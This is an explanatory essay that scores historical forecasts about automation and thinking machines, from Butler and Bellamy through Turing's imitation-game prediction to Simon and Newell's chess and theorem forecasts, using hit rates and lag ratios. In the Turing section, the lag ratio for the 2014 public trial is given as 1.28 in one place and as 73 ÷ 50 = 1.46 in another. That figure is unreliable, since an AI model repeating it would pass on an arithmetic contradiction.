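# How Predictions About Machines and Automation Made Between 1850 and 1980 Turned Out

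## How an old prediction is scored

Between 1850 and 1980, inventors, economists, computer scientists, novelists and panels of experts made hundreds of predictions about automation, robots and thinking machines. Many came with a date, and most of those dates have passed. If the forecasters were mostly right, or mostly wrong in the same direction, readers could use that record to decide how far to trust today's forecasts about artificial intelligence and how to adjust them.

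Scoring a prediction fairly is hard because a forecaster can be right about one thing and wrong about another in the same sentence, so it helps to judge timing, mechanism and social effect separately. Timing is whether the machine arrived by the predicted date and, if not, how far off the date was. Mechanism is the technical means the forecaster expected. Social effect is how the forecaster thought the machine would change work, income, leisure or institutions. For example, someone in 1900 who predicted that people would cross the Atlantic in steam-driven airships within thirty years, and that this would end war, would score well on timing but badly on mechanism and social effect.

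### The arithmetic

For a batch of predictions the simplest figure is the hit rate, the share that came true: 12 out of 20 makes 60%. From a hit rate alone nobody can see whether the other eight were a year late or a century late. For that there is the lag ratio:

lag ratio = years the event actually took ÷ years predicted

If a forecaster in 1930 expected a machine in 20 years and it came in 1960, the lag ratio is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, and a ratio above 1 means it was too early. If the event has still not happened, the forecast is unresolved and only its minimum ratio is known. For example, a machine predicted in 1970 for 1990 that still did not exist in December 2026 has a ratio of at least 56 ÷ 20 = 2.8.

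Calibration and the Brier score apply only where the forecaster stated a probability. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and what happens, so that of ten things a forecaster calls 90% likely, about nine should come true. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

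Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Few forecasters before 1980 gave probabilities, though Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener came close in 1967 when they sorted their predictions by likelihood.

### Turing's forecast of 1950

The British mathematician Alan Turing made a forecast precise enough to score this way. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. People now call this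 the Turing test and usually play it with the interrogator trying to tell a human from a machine.

Turing added a dated prediction about how well machines would do. Its conditions, in his words, were these:

1. The date is "in about fifty years' time", so about 2000.
2. The machine is a computer "with a storage capacity of about 10^9". Turing counted storage in binary digits, which makes this 125 megabytes.
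3. The judge is "an average interrogator".
4. That judge will "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification".
5. The judge decides "after five minutes of questioning".

Later writers have often taken Turing's 70% as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) misstates it further, as a better than 70% chance that the machine will pass. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that Turing's standard for the game was the comparison with the man and the woman. The 70% was only his guess at how far machines would have got by the end of the century.

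In 1950 Turing predicted that in about 50 years a machine would fool 30% of judges after five minutes of questioning, but machines had not got that far by 2000. The main public trial was the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest that began in Boston in November 1991, when Turing's figure was already the usual one to quote, as in Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*, the contest's best result came in 2008, when the top program fooled 3 of 12 judges, or 25%. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, also found that no machine reached 30% that year. In 2014 the organisers of another event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to forgive its limited conversation, and critics complained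 that such contests ran very few trials. If we accept the claim, the prediction took 64 years to come true instead of 50, a lag ratio of 1.28.

Better evidence came from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. They began with a public website, where visitors chatted for up to five minutes with one partner and then said whether it was a person or a program. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they tried many sets of instructions on GPT-4, a large language model (a program that learns to produce language from a large amount of text). With the best set, visitors judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of 855 games. They judged real people to be human in 66%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%. Jones and Bergen treated the result as exploratory because the players were volunteers from social media, some of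 whom pretended to be machines for fun.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, recruited 500 paid participants, assigned them to groups at random and registered their hypotheses in advance. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, against 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA. They therefore identified GPT-4 correctly in 46% of games, far below the 70% limit in Turing's prediction. This was the first controlled study to meet his conditions on judge, result and length, although each interrogator talked to one partner instead of the two Turing specified.

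Jones and Bergen removed that departure in 2025, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full account. Interrogators held two conversations side by side on a split screen, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes chose which was human. Across 1,023 games, with students and paid online workers as players, they picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that persona the figures fell to 36% and 38%, so the interrogators were right 64% and 62% of the time. That is still within Turing's limit of 70%, though the students alone exceeded it. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, only seven points short of Turing's 30% mark,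 which suggests that the mark was low. But part of ELIZA's score came from interrogators who thought it too rude to be a modern AI, and nobody in 1966 would have reasoned that way.

The lag ratio for Turing's prediction is 73 ÷ 50 = 1.46 if the public trial counts as fulfilling it, 1.48 if the controlled study of 2024 does, and 1.5 if the three-player game does. Turing predicted what it would be *possible* to programme, and that point may have come before any of the tests, so these ratios are, if anything, slightly high.

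*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) disputes the result, partly because interrogators in the three-player experiment got worse at spotting the machine over time, when practice ought to have helped. Temtsin and colleagues also cite ten seven-minute games in which interrogators caught ChatGPT-4 nine times, though they consider these games too few and too poorly documented to be conclusive. Their own experiment is a more serious challenge. In 37 three-player games with no time limit, only one interrogator mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They suspect that the five-minute limit explains the earlier successes. Jones and Bergen had tried 15 minutes, and interrogators still chose GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%. LLaMa had reached 65% at five minutes among the same kind of paid workers, so extra time may help interrogators a little. None of this changes whether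 the 1950 forecast came true, because Turing specified five minutes. It does matter a good deal to whether a machine has passed the test as he first described it, which is still disputed.

Turing was wrong about how much storage the machine would need but surprisingly right about the method. He wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 binary digits. That much storage arrived on schedule, as an ordinary desktop computer in 2000 had 128 megabytes of memory, or about 10^9 binary digits, but nobody knew how to make such a machine hold a conversation. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6.5 × 10^12 binary digits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. A smaller model might do as well, but Jones and Bergen had already put the gap at several orders of magnitude in 2023. Turing also mentioned estimates of the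 brain's capacity from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits and said he inclined to the lower ones. LLaMa's storage is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

Turing thought the difficulty was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that pace could finish in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (That is about 1.1 × 10^9 digits, if they worked every day.) To do it faster, he proposed writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the changes that helped. Rewards and punishments would be part of the teaching, but the machine would get most of its information through other channels. The teacher would be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

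That is a fair sketch of how people make language models, which start with almost no knowledge, learn from text, and then learn further from feedback that works as reward. Turing was wrong to assume that the machine would need about as much schooling as a human child, since a large model takes in more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. He also left other routes open, including a machine with a complete system of logic built in. One small detail of his specimen dialogue holds up well. The witness, asked to add 34957 to 70764, waits thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen attributes the modern models' win to their making the mistakes a person would make.

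Turing predicted that by the end of the century one would "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He thought the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so this was a forecast about words and educated opinion. An essay in The New Atlantis reads the prediction as his verdict on machines, and credits him with accepting that we will call a machine a thinking being only if its answers make us picture a human one. The part about words has come true. People talk of computers thinking every day, and companies sell chatbots with a "thinking" mode. But anyone who says in earnest that a machine thinks should still expect an argument, and philosophers who hold that intelligence needs the right inner workings are not persuaded by how well it converses. Counted strictly, the forecast is unresolved, with a lag ratio of at least 76 ÷ 50, or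 1.52.

### Obstacles to scoring

Few old forecasts are as easy to score as Turing's. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. His report, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, mostly explains why he could not.

Vague wording is the first difficulty in scoring an old prediction. A 1964 forecast had automation advancing by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A scorer has to decide how many services count as many, and whether a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else has a high IQ. Another forecast from that year predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Even exact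 forecasts can be awkward to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, and a later attempt to verify it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted from 15.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, or used words like "possibly", which different readers take to mean very different things. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence and overconfident if they claimed 90%. There is also usually no measure of how difficult the predictions were. A forecaster can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. Correcting for this requires a baseline, such as a simple extension of the existing trend or a poll of ordinary educated people taken at the time, and hardly anyone collected one.

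Muehlhauser turned to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had avoided most of these faults by asking experts precise questions about politics and economics and recording their probabilities. The experts' accuracy fell less with longer forecasts than Muehlhauser had supposed, though people often cite Tetlock for the claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance after five years. Experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years, and about 16 for forecasts of mostly three to five. Hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due, so this is weak evidence about predictions made fifty years ahead.

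Selection bias enters before any scoring starts, because the predictions we remember are the strikingly right and the strikingly wrong ones. Muehlhauser noticed that writers list a few prescient examples if they think long-range forecasting is feasible, and a few bad misses if they think it is hopeless. Neither list is useful for estimating a hit rate. Turing's forecast is also remembered, because of the test attached to it, so its lag ratio of 1.5 is no guide to what was normal. The best protection is to take a whole list that someone drew up at one time and score every item on it, including the dull ones.

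### The scoring date

Scoring rules can also make a correct description count as a wrong forecast. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of several hundred old forecasts, in which scorers treated each one as a claim that something would *first* happen in a given year. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the stations had had those antennas since 1972, so the scorers recorded an error of 13 years.

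The choice of scoring date matters more. Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, called Turing's 70% prediction "disconfirmed" after the Loebner contest of 2000 and saw no serious competitor on the horizon. Moor was right that the prediction failed for 2000, and later events can't change that. But a reader in 2001 could easily have concluded that such a machine would never come, when it was about 25 years away. Turing later gave a much longer estimate, which Shah and Warwick recall as at least 100 years. If the experiments of 2023 to 2025 settle that prediction as well, his later estimate was too long.

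Averaging only the forecasts that have come true makes the whole group look more accurate than it was, because it leaves out the longest delays, which are still running. Suppose three forecasters each promised a machine in 20 years. One machine took 25 years, another took 30, and the third still does not exist after 60. The average lag ratio (actual time divided by promised time) for the first two is 1.375. Counting the third at 60 years raises the average to about 1.92, and it will keep rising each year the machine is missing. The median of all three is 1.5 however long the third machine takes, so it is the safer figure for pooling many forecasts.

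## Forecasts made between 1850 and 1940

### Forecasts with no date, or a fictional one

The earliest of these forecasts, *Darwin Among the Machines*, set no date for its prediction, so it has no lag ratio. Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became known as a novelist, sent it as a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863. He applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machines. Butler argued that people select useful machines much as nature selects animals that survive, so machines evolve too, and much faster. People were also giving machines increasing power to regulate themselves, which he thought would one day be to them what intellect is to us. He predicted that "in the course of ages" we would become the inferior race and live under the machines much as horses and dogs live under us, though he expected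 them to treat us kindly.

Butler wrote that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world, that this was only a question of time, and that no truly philosophic mind could doubt it. He gave no date, so the prediction cannot be disproved. It is hard to tell how far he was joking, since he ends by urging people to destroy every machine. He was right that machines develop by selection, since engineers and buyers keep the useful designs and drop the rest. He also noticed that machines often shrink as they improve, as the clock had shrunk to the watch, and computers later did the same. He took both sides on whether machines will ever reproduce without people. He wrote that this work "will remain always in our hands", and a few lines later that machines might develop reproductive organs after all, because people would want them to, so either outcome would fit what he wrote.

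Butler's one claim about labour was that more people every day were "bound down as slaves" to tend machines. This described factory work fairly well for perhaps another century. Since then, factories in rich countries have run more machines with fewer people.

The American journalist Edward Bellamy gave his forecast a date in his 1888 novel *Looking Backward, 2000 to 1887*, in which a rich young Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000. In the preface, a fictional historian writing in December 2000 remarks that the new order of society is less than a century old. Bellamy meant the book as more than entertainment, and wrote in a postscript that great changes were plainly coming and that he expected them to be for the better. The novel became the second-bestselling American novel of the century, after *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, and admirers founded "Bellamy clubs".

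In Bellamy's Boston the state is the only employer, and everyone serves in an "industrial army". The sick and disabled serve in its "invalid corps", which has lighter tasks. People leave the army at 45 and begin what they regard as the main business of life, which is art or science for some and travel, sport and company for most. They usually live to 85 or 90.

None of this had happened by 2000. Americans could then draw a full public pension at 65 or a reduced one at 62, and life expectancy at birth was about 77. General release from work at 45 is still unresolved, with a lag ratio of at least 138 ÷ 112, or 1.23. When his host explains the system, the narrator objects that a man of 45 still has ten years of good manual labour in him and twenty of intellectual work. That would put the end of work at 55 or 65, much closer to actual retirement ages than the host's 45.

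Bellamy's predictions relied more on organisation than on machinery, and one large country came close to trying his system. An introduction to a new edition of *Looking Backward*, written about half a century after the book appeared and reprinted by Project Gutenberg, likened his industrial army to Soviet Russia. It gave Bellamy a fair chance of looking like an authentic prophet after another fifty years. The Soviet state did become almost the only employer, a system broadly similar to Bellamy's, but it did not bring the early retirement he predicted. It set pension ages at 60 for men and 55 for women, and it collapsed in 1991. Bellamy's prediction about music was more accurate. In his Boston, music comes into the house by telephone wire, at whatever volume the listener chooses. Radio was doing this by the 1920s, mostly without the wire.

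### Forecasts for 2000 and 1910

John Elfreth Watkins, a magazine writer, asked scientists and scholars what their own fields would have achieved "before the dawn of 2001" and compiled their answers into a list for the Ladies' Home Journal (1900). The list is an early survey of experts, though Watkins gave no probabilities and did not name the expert behind each forecast. It has 28 headings, or 25 by the count in the Long Now Foundation's *100 year old predictions from 1900*. Most headings cover several loosely related claims, so the share that came true depends on how the scorer splits them. Here are six of the claims about machines.

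| Forecast for 2000 | Timing | Mechanism | Social effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobiles replace working horses | Early: 26 million cars for about 30 million US households by 1930 | Right | Right: the rich keep a few horses for racing and riding |
| Telephone calls to China without an operator | Early, by decades | Partly right: cables and satellites carry most calls, as well as radio | Right: the "hello girl" lost her job |
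| Live pictures and sound from other continents | Early: television crossed the Atlantic in 1962 | Right in outline: cameras, circuits and screens | Partly wrong: Watkins pictured theatre audiences, and most people watched at home |
| Electric trains at 150 miles an hour | Just in time: December 2000 in the US, on short stretches | Right | Wrong: New York to San Francisco still took about three days, not a day and a night |
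| Ready-cooked meals from central electric kitchens | Missed | Half right: the electric mixers and dishwashers came, but into private kitchens | Wrong: most households still bought and cooked their own food |
| Shop goods by pneumatic tube to every home | Missed | Wrong: vans deliver them | Wrong for most of the century: customers fetched their own shopping by car |

Lag ratios mean little here because Watkins was setting a deadline, so a forecast that came true early was not wrong. Television, for example, crossed the Atlantic after 62 years instead of 100, a ratio of 0.62. Four out of six is not a hit rate either, because the six are a selection of his forecasts. A fair count would include his forecasts of peas as large as beets, the extermination of mosquitoes and an alphabet without C, X or Q. It would also include his forecast that airships would never compete with ships and trains for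 passengers, which aeroplanes had disproved on Atlantic routes by the end of the 1950s.

Watkins's reputation rests on his accurate predictions. In 2011, a contributor to The Saturday Evening Post, a magazine Watkins once wrote for, said he deserves to be remembered as a forecaster. But he may not have been unusual. Invention & Technology has praised the inventor Maxim for foreseeing that people would telephone from New York to Peking as easily as from New York to Brooklyn. Watkins made the same forecast about China, with the same comparison to Brooklyn. Both men also foresaw pictures of distant battles and a way to see inside the living body. If educated people were sharing these ideas at the time, the two lists are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

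H. G. Wells complained that forecasts had nearly always been written as fiction and spoiled by satire, and he set out to write a plain one. *Anticipations* (Wells, 1902), first published in 1901, begins with transport. Wells expected motor trucks, motor buses and private motor carriages able to cover 300 miles in a day, and called this "fairly safe prophesying". He was right, though he gave no date more specific than the coming decades.

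Wells also made a riskier, dated forecast. He expected bus companies, held up by horses on ordinary roads, to win the right to build private roads for fast traffic. These would be wide and probably asphalt, with the two directions separated and bridges instead of crossings. By 1910, he wrote, English magazine readers would be surprised to learn that America and Germany had thousands of miles of them. This describes a motorway very well, and England did lag behind, opening its first in 1958. But Germany had roughly 2,000 miles of motorway only at the end of 1939, 38 years after the book instead of nine, a lag ratio of 4.2. The United States did not begin its national network until 1956. Wells expected private companies to build these roads, but governments built most of them.

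H. G. Wells wrongly blamed the width of railway track, which engineers had copied from horse carts, for limiting the speed of trains. He reported that most authorities thought trains on existing railways could go no faster than fifty miles an hour. In 1964, Japanese trains ran at 130 miles an hour on track of the same width.

Wells assumed that the private carriage he predicted would have a paid driver. Its owner could sleep on the road, stop to pick flowers or have the carriage wait, and would have to change nothing on the way "unless it is the driver". Driving did become a paid job for some trucks, buses and taxis, but most car owners drove themselves, and the paid chauffeur became a luxury.

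### Wise's count of American forecasts

The historian George Wise tried to measure how accurate forecasters were in general. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years about new technology and its effects with what had happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped a little at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. People who expected things to stay as they were did about as well as people who expected change. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

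O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* lists Wise's results by category. Wise collected many forecasts whose outcomes he could determine and divided them among 18 areas, including computers and factory automation. Forecasters did worst on housing, where 4 of 22 forecasts (18%) were right, and best on new materials, where 14 of 18 (78%) were right. In the median area, 45% of forecasts were right, and the middle half of the areas ranged from 38% to 51%.

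Much of that spread may be luck. Suppose that each area held about 20 forecasts, like the two whose sizes are given, and that forecasters had the same 45% chance of being right in every area. The middle half of the areas would then fall between roughly 37% and 53% by chance, which is almost what Wise found. Housing and new materials stand out, but some of the 18 areas must come first and last. The results therefore give little reason to trust forecasters more on some subjects than on others. The textbook also calls these results much better than chance, which is hard to justify because nobody knows how often an uninformed guesser would have been right about the same forecasts. That rate would be half only if each forecast had two equally likely outcomes.

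Wise judged the forecasts himself and kept only those he could judge. This was sensible, since Muehlhauser's later attempt for Open Philanthropy also failed because of vague forecasts. But Wise's result therefore covers only clear forecasts, and many predictions were unclear.

The category "in the process of fulfilment" is a bigger problem, because a trend that matches a forecast in the year of scoring can later stop or reverse. If Wise had started two years earlier and included Bellamy, a judge in 1976 could reasonably have marked his forecast of early retirement as in progress, since American men had been leaving work at younger ages for decades. But in the 1990s they began to stay longer. Wise counted such cases together with the forecasts that had already come true, and the total was still under half, so the share that had fully come true by 1976 was probably even lower.

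Forecasts can look more accurate when they are scored later. In 1938 Popular Mechanics described newspapers arriving by radio every morning at a machine in the home, and in 1940 it predicted video calls. Both would have looked like failures or curiosities in 1976, and both are ordinary now, though the newspaper comes over the internet. *Technological predictions*, Wang's blog post about a picture book of the magazine's forecasts, gives both examples. Wang's impression was that most of the predictions from before 1950 had come true, while Wise's figure was fewer than half. Wang had more years of hindsight, but the difference more likely comes from how the forecasts were selected. The science fiction author Greg Benford chose them for the book, which Wang himself warned was whimsical and not systematic.

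Some of the gap in accuracy between forecasts of technology and forecasts of its effects may come from the scoring, because effects are harder to check. A study published by the Center for Inquiry (1997) compared predictions by experts and psychics. One of the experts, the anthropologist Ashley Montagu, predicted that church-going would rise while religion and spiritual values declined. The scorers could check attendance but had no objective way to check the rest, so they recorded a "partial hit". They gave the same mark to predictions that came true late. Even under these lenient rules, neither the experts nor the psychics predicted the future with any accuracy, which agrees with Wise's finding about expertise. Wise kept only forecasts he could judge, which should have removed the worst of the problem of uncheckable predictions, so the gap he found is probably real.

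### Housework

Graeme Gooday's *Electrical futures past* (2005) describes how electrical writers and novelists of the late 19th century borrowed from Bellamy and Jules Verne to make self-fulfilling prophecies that electrical machines would meet all the main practical needs of life. Watkins's list includes some of these predictions. Wells discussed domestic service in *Anticipations*, and a magazine reprinted the passage in April 1902 as *Will There Be Servants in 2000 A.D*. By 1918 General Electric was advertising the vacuum cleaner as better than a maid, because it did not quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages.

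Someone who had predicted that household appliances would spread and maids would disappear would have been right on both counts. Appliances spread quickly. In Zanesville, Ohio, slightly more than half of households had a vacuum cleaner in 1926, and just over a quarter had an electric washer. By 1941, 52% of all American households owned an electric washer or could use one in their building. The number of servants fell from about 91 per thousand households in 1910 to 58 in 1920.

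But housewives' working hours did not fall. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan reports in Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* that the earliest time studies, from the first three decades of the 20th century, found that the average American housewife did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week. The samples were small, and researchers disagreed about whether taking children to the playground was work, but the results were fairly consistent. Half a century later, studies with much larger samples still found 50 to 60 hours, or 35 for women who also had full-time jobs. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

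Cowan explains this with the history of each machine. Servants were leaving domestic work just as the vacuum cleaner arrived, so in better-off homes the machine moved work from a paid maid to an unpaid wife. Poorer families moved to larger homes with more carpet and cleaned it every week, where people had once beaten their rugs twice a year. The electric washer put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business, and laundry moved back into the home. Standards also rose. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing, and teenagers began to change their underwear every day. By the 1980s the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. The machines made each hour of work more productive, and families used the gain to have cleaner clothes.

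The car did the most to undo the time savings. Once housewives could drive, shops stopped delivering, doctors stopped making house calls, and women made the trips instead. One time-study expert estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. The driver in Wells's forecast was often the housewife. Watkins had expected machinery to bring the shopping to the house, but for most of the century it had the opposite effect.

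Later work supports Cowan's account of the decades when the appliances spread, but gives less support to her account of the years after. Scientific American's *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) also found that women without jobs spent as long on housework as such women had fifty years before. NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* reports the economist Valerie Ramey's estimates, which draw on thousands of time diaries. Housewives' hours fell by about six a week between 1900 and 1965, and changes in the number and age of their children and in their own education account for all of the fall. Electricity, running water and washing machines had little effect on their hours. After 1965 housewives' hours fell by another seven a week, and changes in the household explain almost none of that. The Wilson Quarterly's *How Mothers Find Time* reports a steeper fall for mothers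 at home, from more than 37 hours a week in 1965 to 25 in 1995. It must use a narrower definition of housework, because its 1965 figure is so far below Cowan's. Cowan's claim that little had changed by 1980 is therefore probably too strong.

Ramey found that the total time households spent on unpaid work at home, adjusted for household size, stayed roughly constant from 1900 to 2005. Over that period, the time spent by women aged 18 to 64 fell by 18 hours a week, while the time spent by men of the same ages rose by 13.

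The appliances did have a large social effect, though not by saving time. The share of married women in paid work rose from 24.8% in 1950 to 50.1% in 1980. Cowan says that most of them needed the money, and rejects as absurd the common explanation that machines had left them with nothing to do at home. The washing machine removed the heavy labour, so that a woman could do two jobs without ruining her health. Cowan gives as much credit to vaccines and antibiotics, which few people count as household technology. Before them, measles could keep a mother at the bedside for a month, and pneumonia for six.

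The forecasters wrongly assumed that the amount of work was fixed, so a faster machine would shorten the day. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes also expected machinery to bring leisure, predicting a fifteen-hour week of paid work. Promoters of household robots later repeated the promise of leisure for housewives.

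## Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Most forecasters before 1940 wrote about machines that moved or washed things. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, made ten-year predictions about machines that think. He gave the talk in Pittsburgh at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to plan such things as factory schedules. He had written it with Allen Newell, who worked at Carnegie and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. It was published early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

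Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years:

1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

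Simon and Newell's four predictions are easier to judge than Butler's or Bellamy's because each is about a specific event, and all had a deadline of November 1967. None had clearly come true by then.

### The evidence in 1957

Simon and Newell called a problem well structured if someone could put it into numbers and solve it by a known method. Most of an executive's problems are not like that. In their example, someone drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words rather than numbers. They believed people solve such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search to a few promising options and sometimes miss the answer. They thought computers could do the same.

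Simon and Newell's best evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they wrote with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at RAND. It searched for proofs in symbolic logic by comparing its current formula with the target formula and choosing steps that reduced the difference. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that before the program ran on a computer, Simon tested it by having his wife, his children and some graduate students each act as one part of it.

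The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. Simon told Stewart (1994), in *Omni Interview*, that he picked the book because it happened to be on his shelf. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, all of which people had already proved. According to *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a review of Simon's autobiography, Simon wrote to Russell that the proofs involved "genuine 'discovery'". Russell replied that he wished he and Whitehead had known of this before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand".

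Simon's other evidence was weaker. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints his list. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors, and another played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Several could play rudimentary chess. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music that "a competent judge" had told Simon was aesthetically interesting. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples.

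The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal that it was irresponsible to say machines think, learn and create without defining those words. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, answered that they meant the words exactly as people use them about humans.

### Chess

On 11 May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, which Hoekenga describes in *Mind over Machine*. That was 40 years after the prediction instead of 10, a lag ratio of 4. A strict scorer could treat the prediction as void, since championships were closed to computers and Simon and Newell had made an exception for that. If "champion" means reliably stronger than any human, a better date is 2006, which gives a ratio of 4.9. Computers had only drawn their matches with Kasparov in 2003, but in 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the next champion,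 Vladimir Kramnik.

Langlois (2002) reports in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that in 1994 Simon counted all his predictions as fulfilled except the one about chess, which he said was off by only a factor of four. No computer had yet beaten the champion, so he was in effect predicting that one would in 1997, forty years after the original ten-year prediction, and a computer did beat the champion that year.

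The machine that won did not play the way Simon expected. He told Stewart that a player choosing among 20 moves, each with 20 possible replies, faces 400 positions, and that a further move makes 8,000. People can't search that many, and Simon reported good evidence that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities. He and his colleague William Chase showed players a position from a real game for five seconds. A grandmaster could put back 24 or 25 pieces correctly, and a weekend player six or seven. When the pieces were placed at random, the grandmaster did hardly better than the weekend player. Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar patterns and use them to pick out the few moves worth examining.

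Simon wanted computers to play chess by searching selectively. His group's first chess program, from the late 1950s, did this but played badly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus liked to point out that it lost to a ten-year-old, though Simon said the child was "a pretty bright one". Simon's later program, MATER, did better at the narrower task of finding forced checkmates. It never considered more than 100 choices and found most of the famous combinations in chess books, some of them eight moves deep.

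Selective search is hard because a programmer has to write down in advance what makes a move worth examining, and if the rules discard the winning move, more searching won't find it. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who became a computer scientist at Carnegie, read the articles about the first program and laughed at the prediction. According to his recollection in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, nobody could build a program in the human style until machines could learn, because no person could keep adjusting that many rules by hand.

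Deep Blue examined roughly 100 million to 200 million positions a second. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, said it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way." It did rely on alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut that several people, including Simon and Newell, invented independently. If a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a rook, it can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because the opponent can always choose the one that wins the rook. Alpha-beta pruning needs no judgement about chess and never changes the result of the search. With 35 legal moves a turn, looking ten turns ahead (five for each side) means examining about 2.8 quadrillion positions. With alpha-beta pruning and the best possible ordering of moves, a program needs to examine only about 105 million, which would take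 Deep Blue roughly a second.

Gobet (2001), a former colleague, says in his obituary *Herbert A. Simon* that Simon was pleased by Deep Blue's win but disappointed that brute force had achieved it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also class AlphaZero, Google's 2017 chess program, as brute force, because it learned by playing millions of games against itself. That is fair for its training, but in play AlphaZero was far more selective than its rivals. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, against about 70 million for the conventional program it beat, because a neural network had learned to recognise promising moves. This is close to Simon's picture of a grandmaster, sixty years after his prediction, though AlphaZero worked out the patterns for itself instead of copying them from experts.

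Skeptics also made wrong predictions. In about 1973 the chess player David Levy wrote that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction, as quoted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. He changed his mind within six years.

### An important new theorem

The verdict on the theorem prediction depends on what "discover" and "important" mean. These are the main candidates.

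| Result | Lag ratio | Origin of the problem | The machine's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | 1.9 | Francis Guthrie, 1852 | Checked nearly 2,000 cases in a proof that people had designed |
| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 3.9 | Herbert Robbins, 1933 | Found the proof in about eight days of searching |
| Multiplying 4×4 tables of complex numbers in 48 steps, 2025 | 6.8 | People asked for fewer steps than the 49 of a 1969 method | Found the method |
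| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 6.9 | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Produced the proof |

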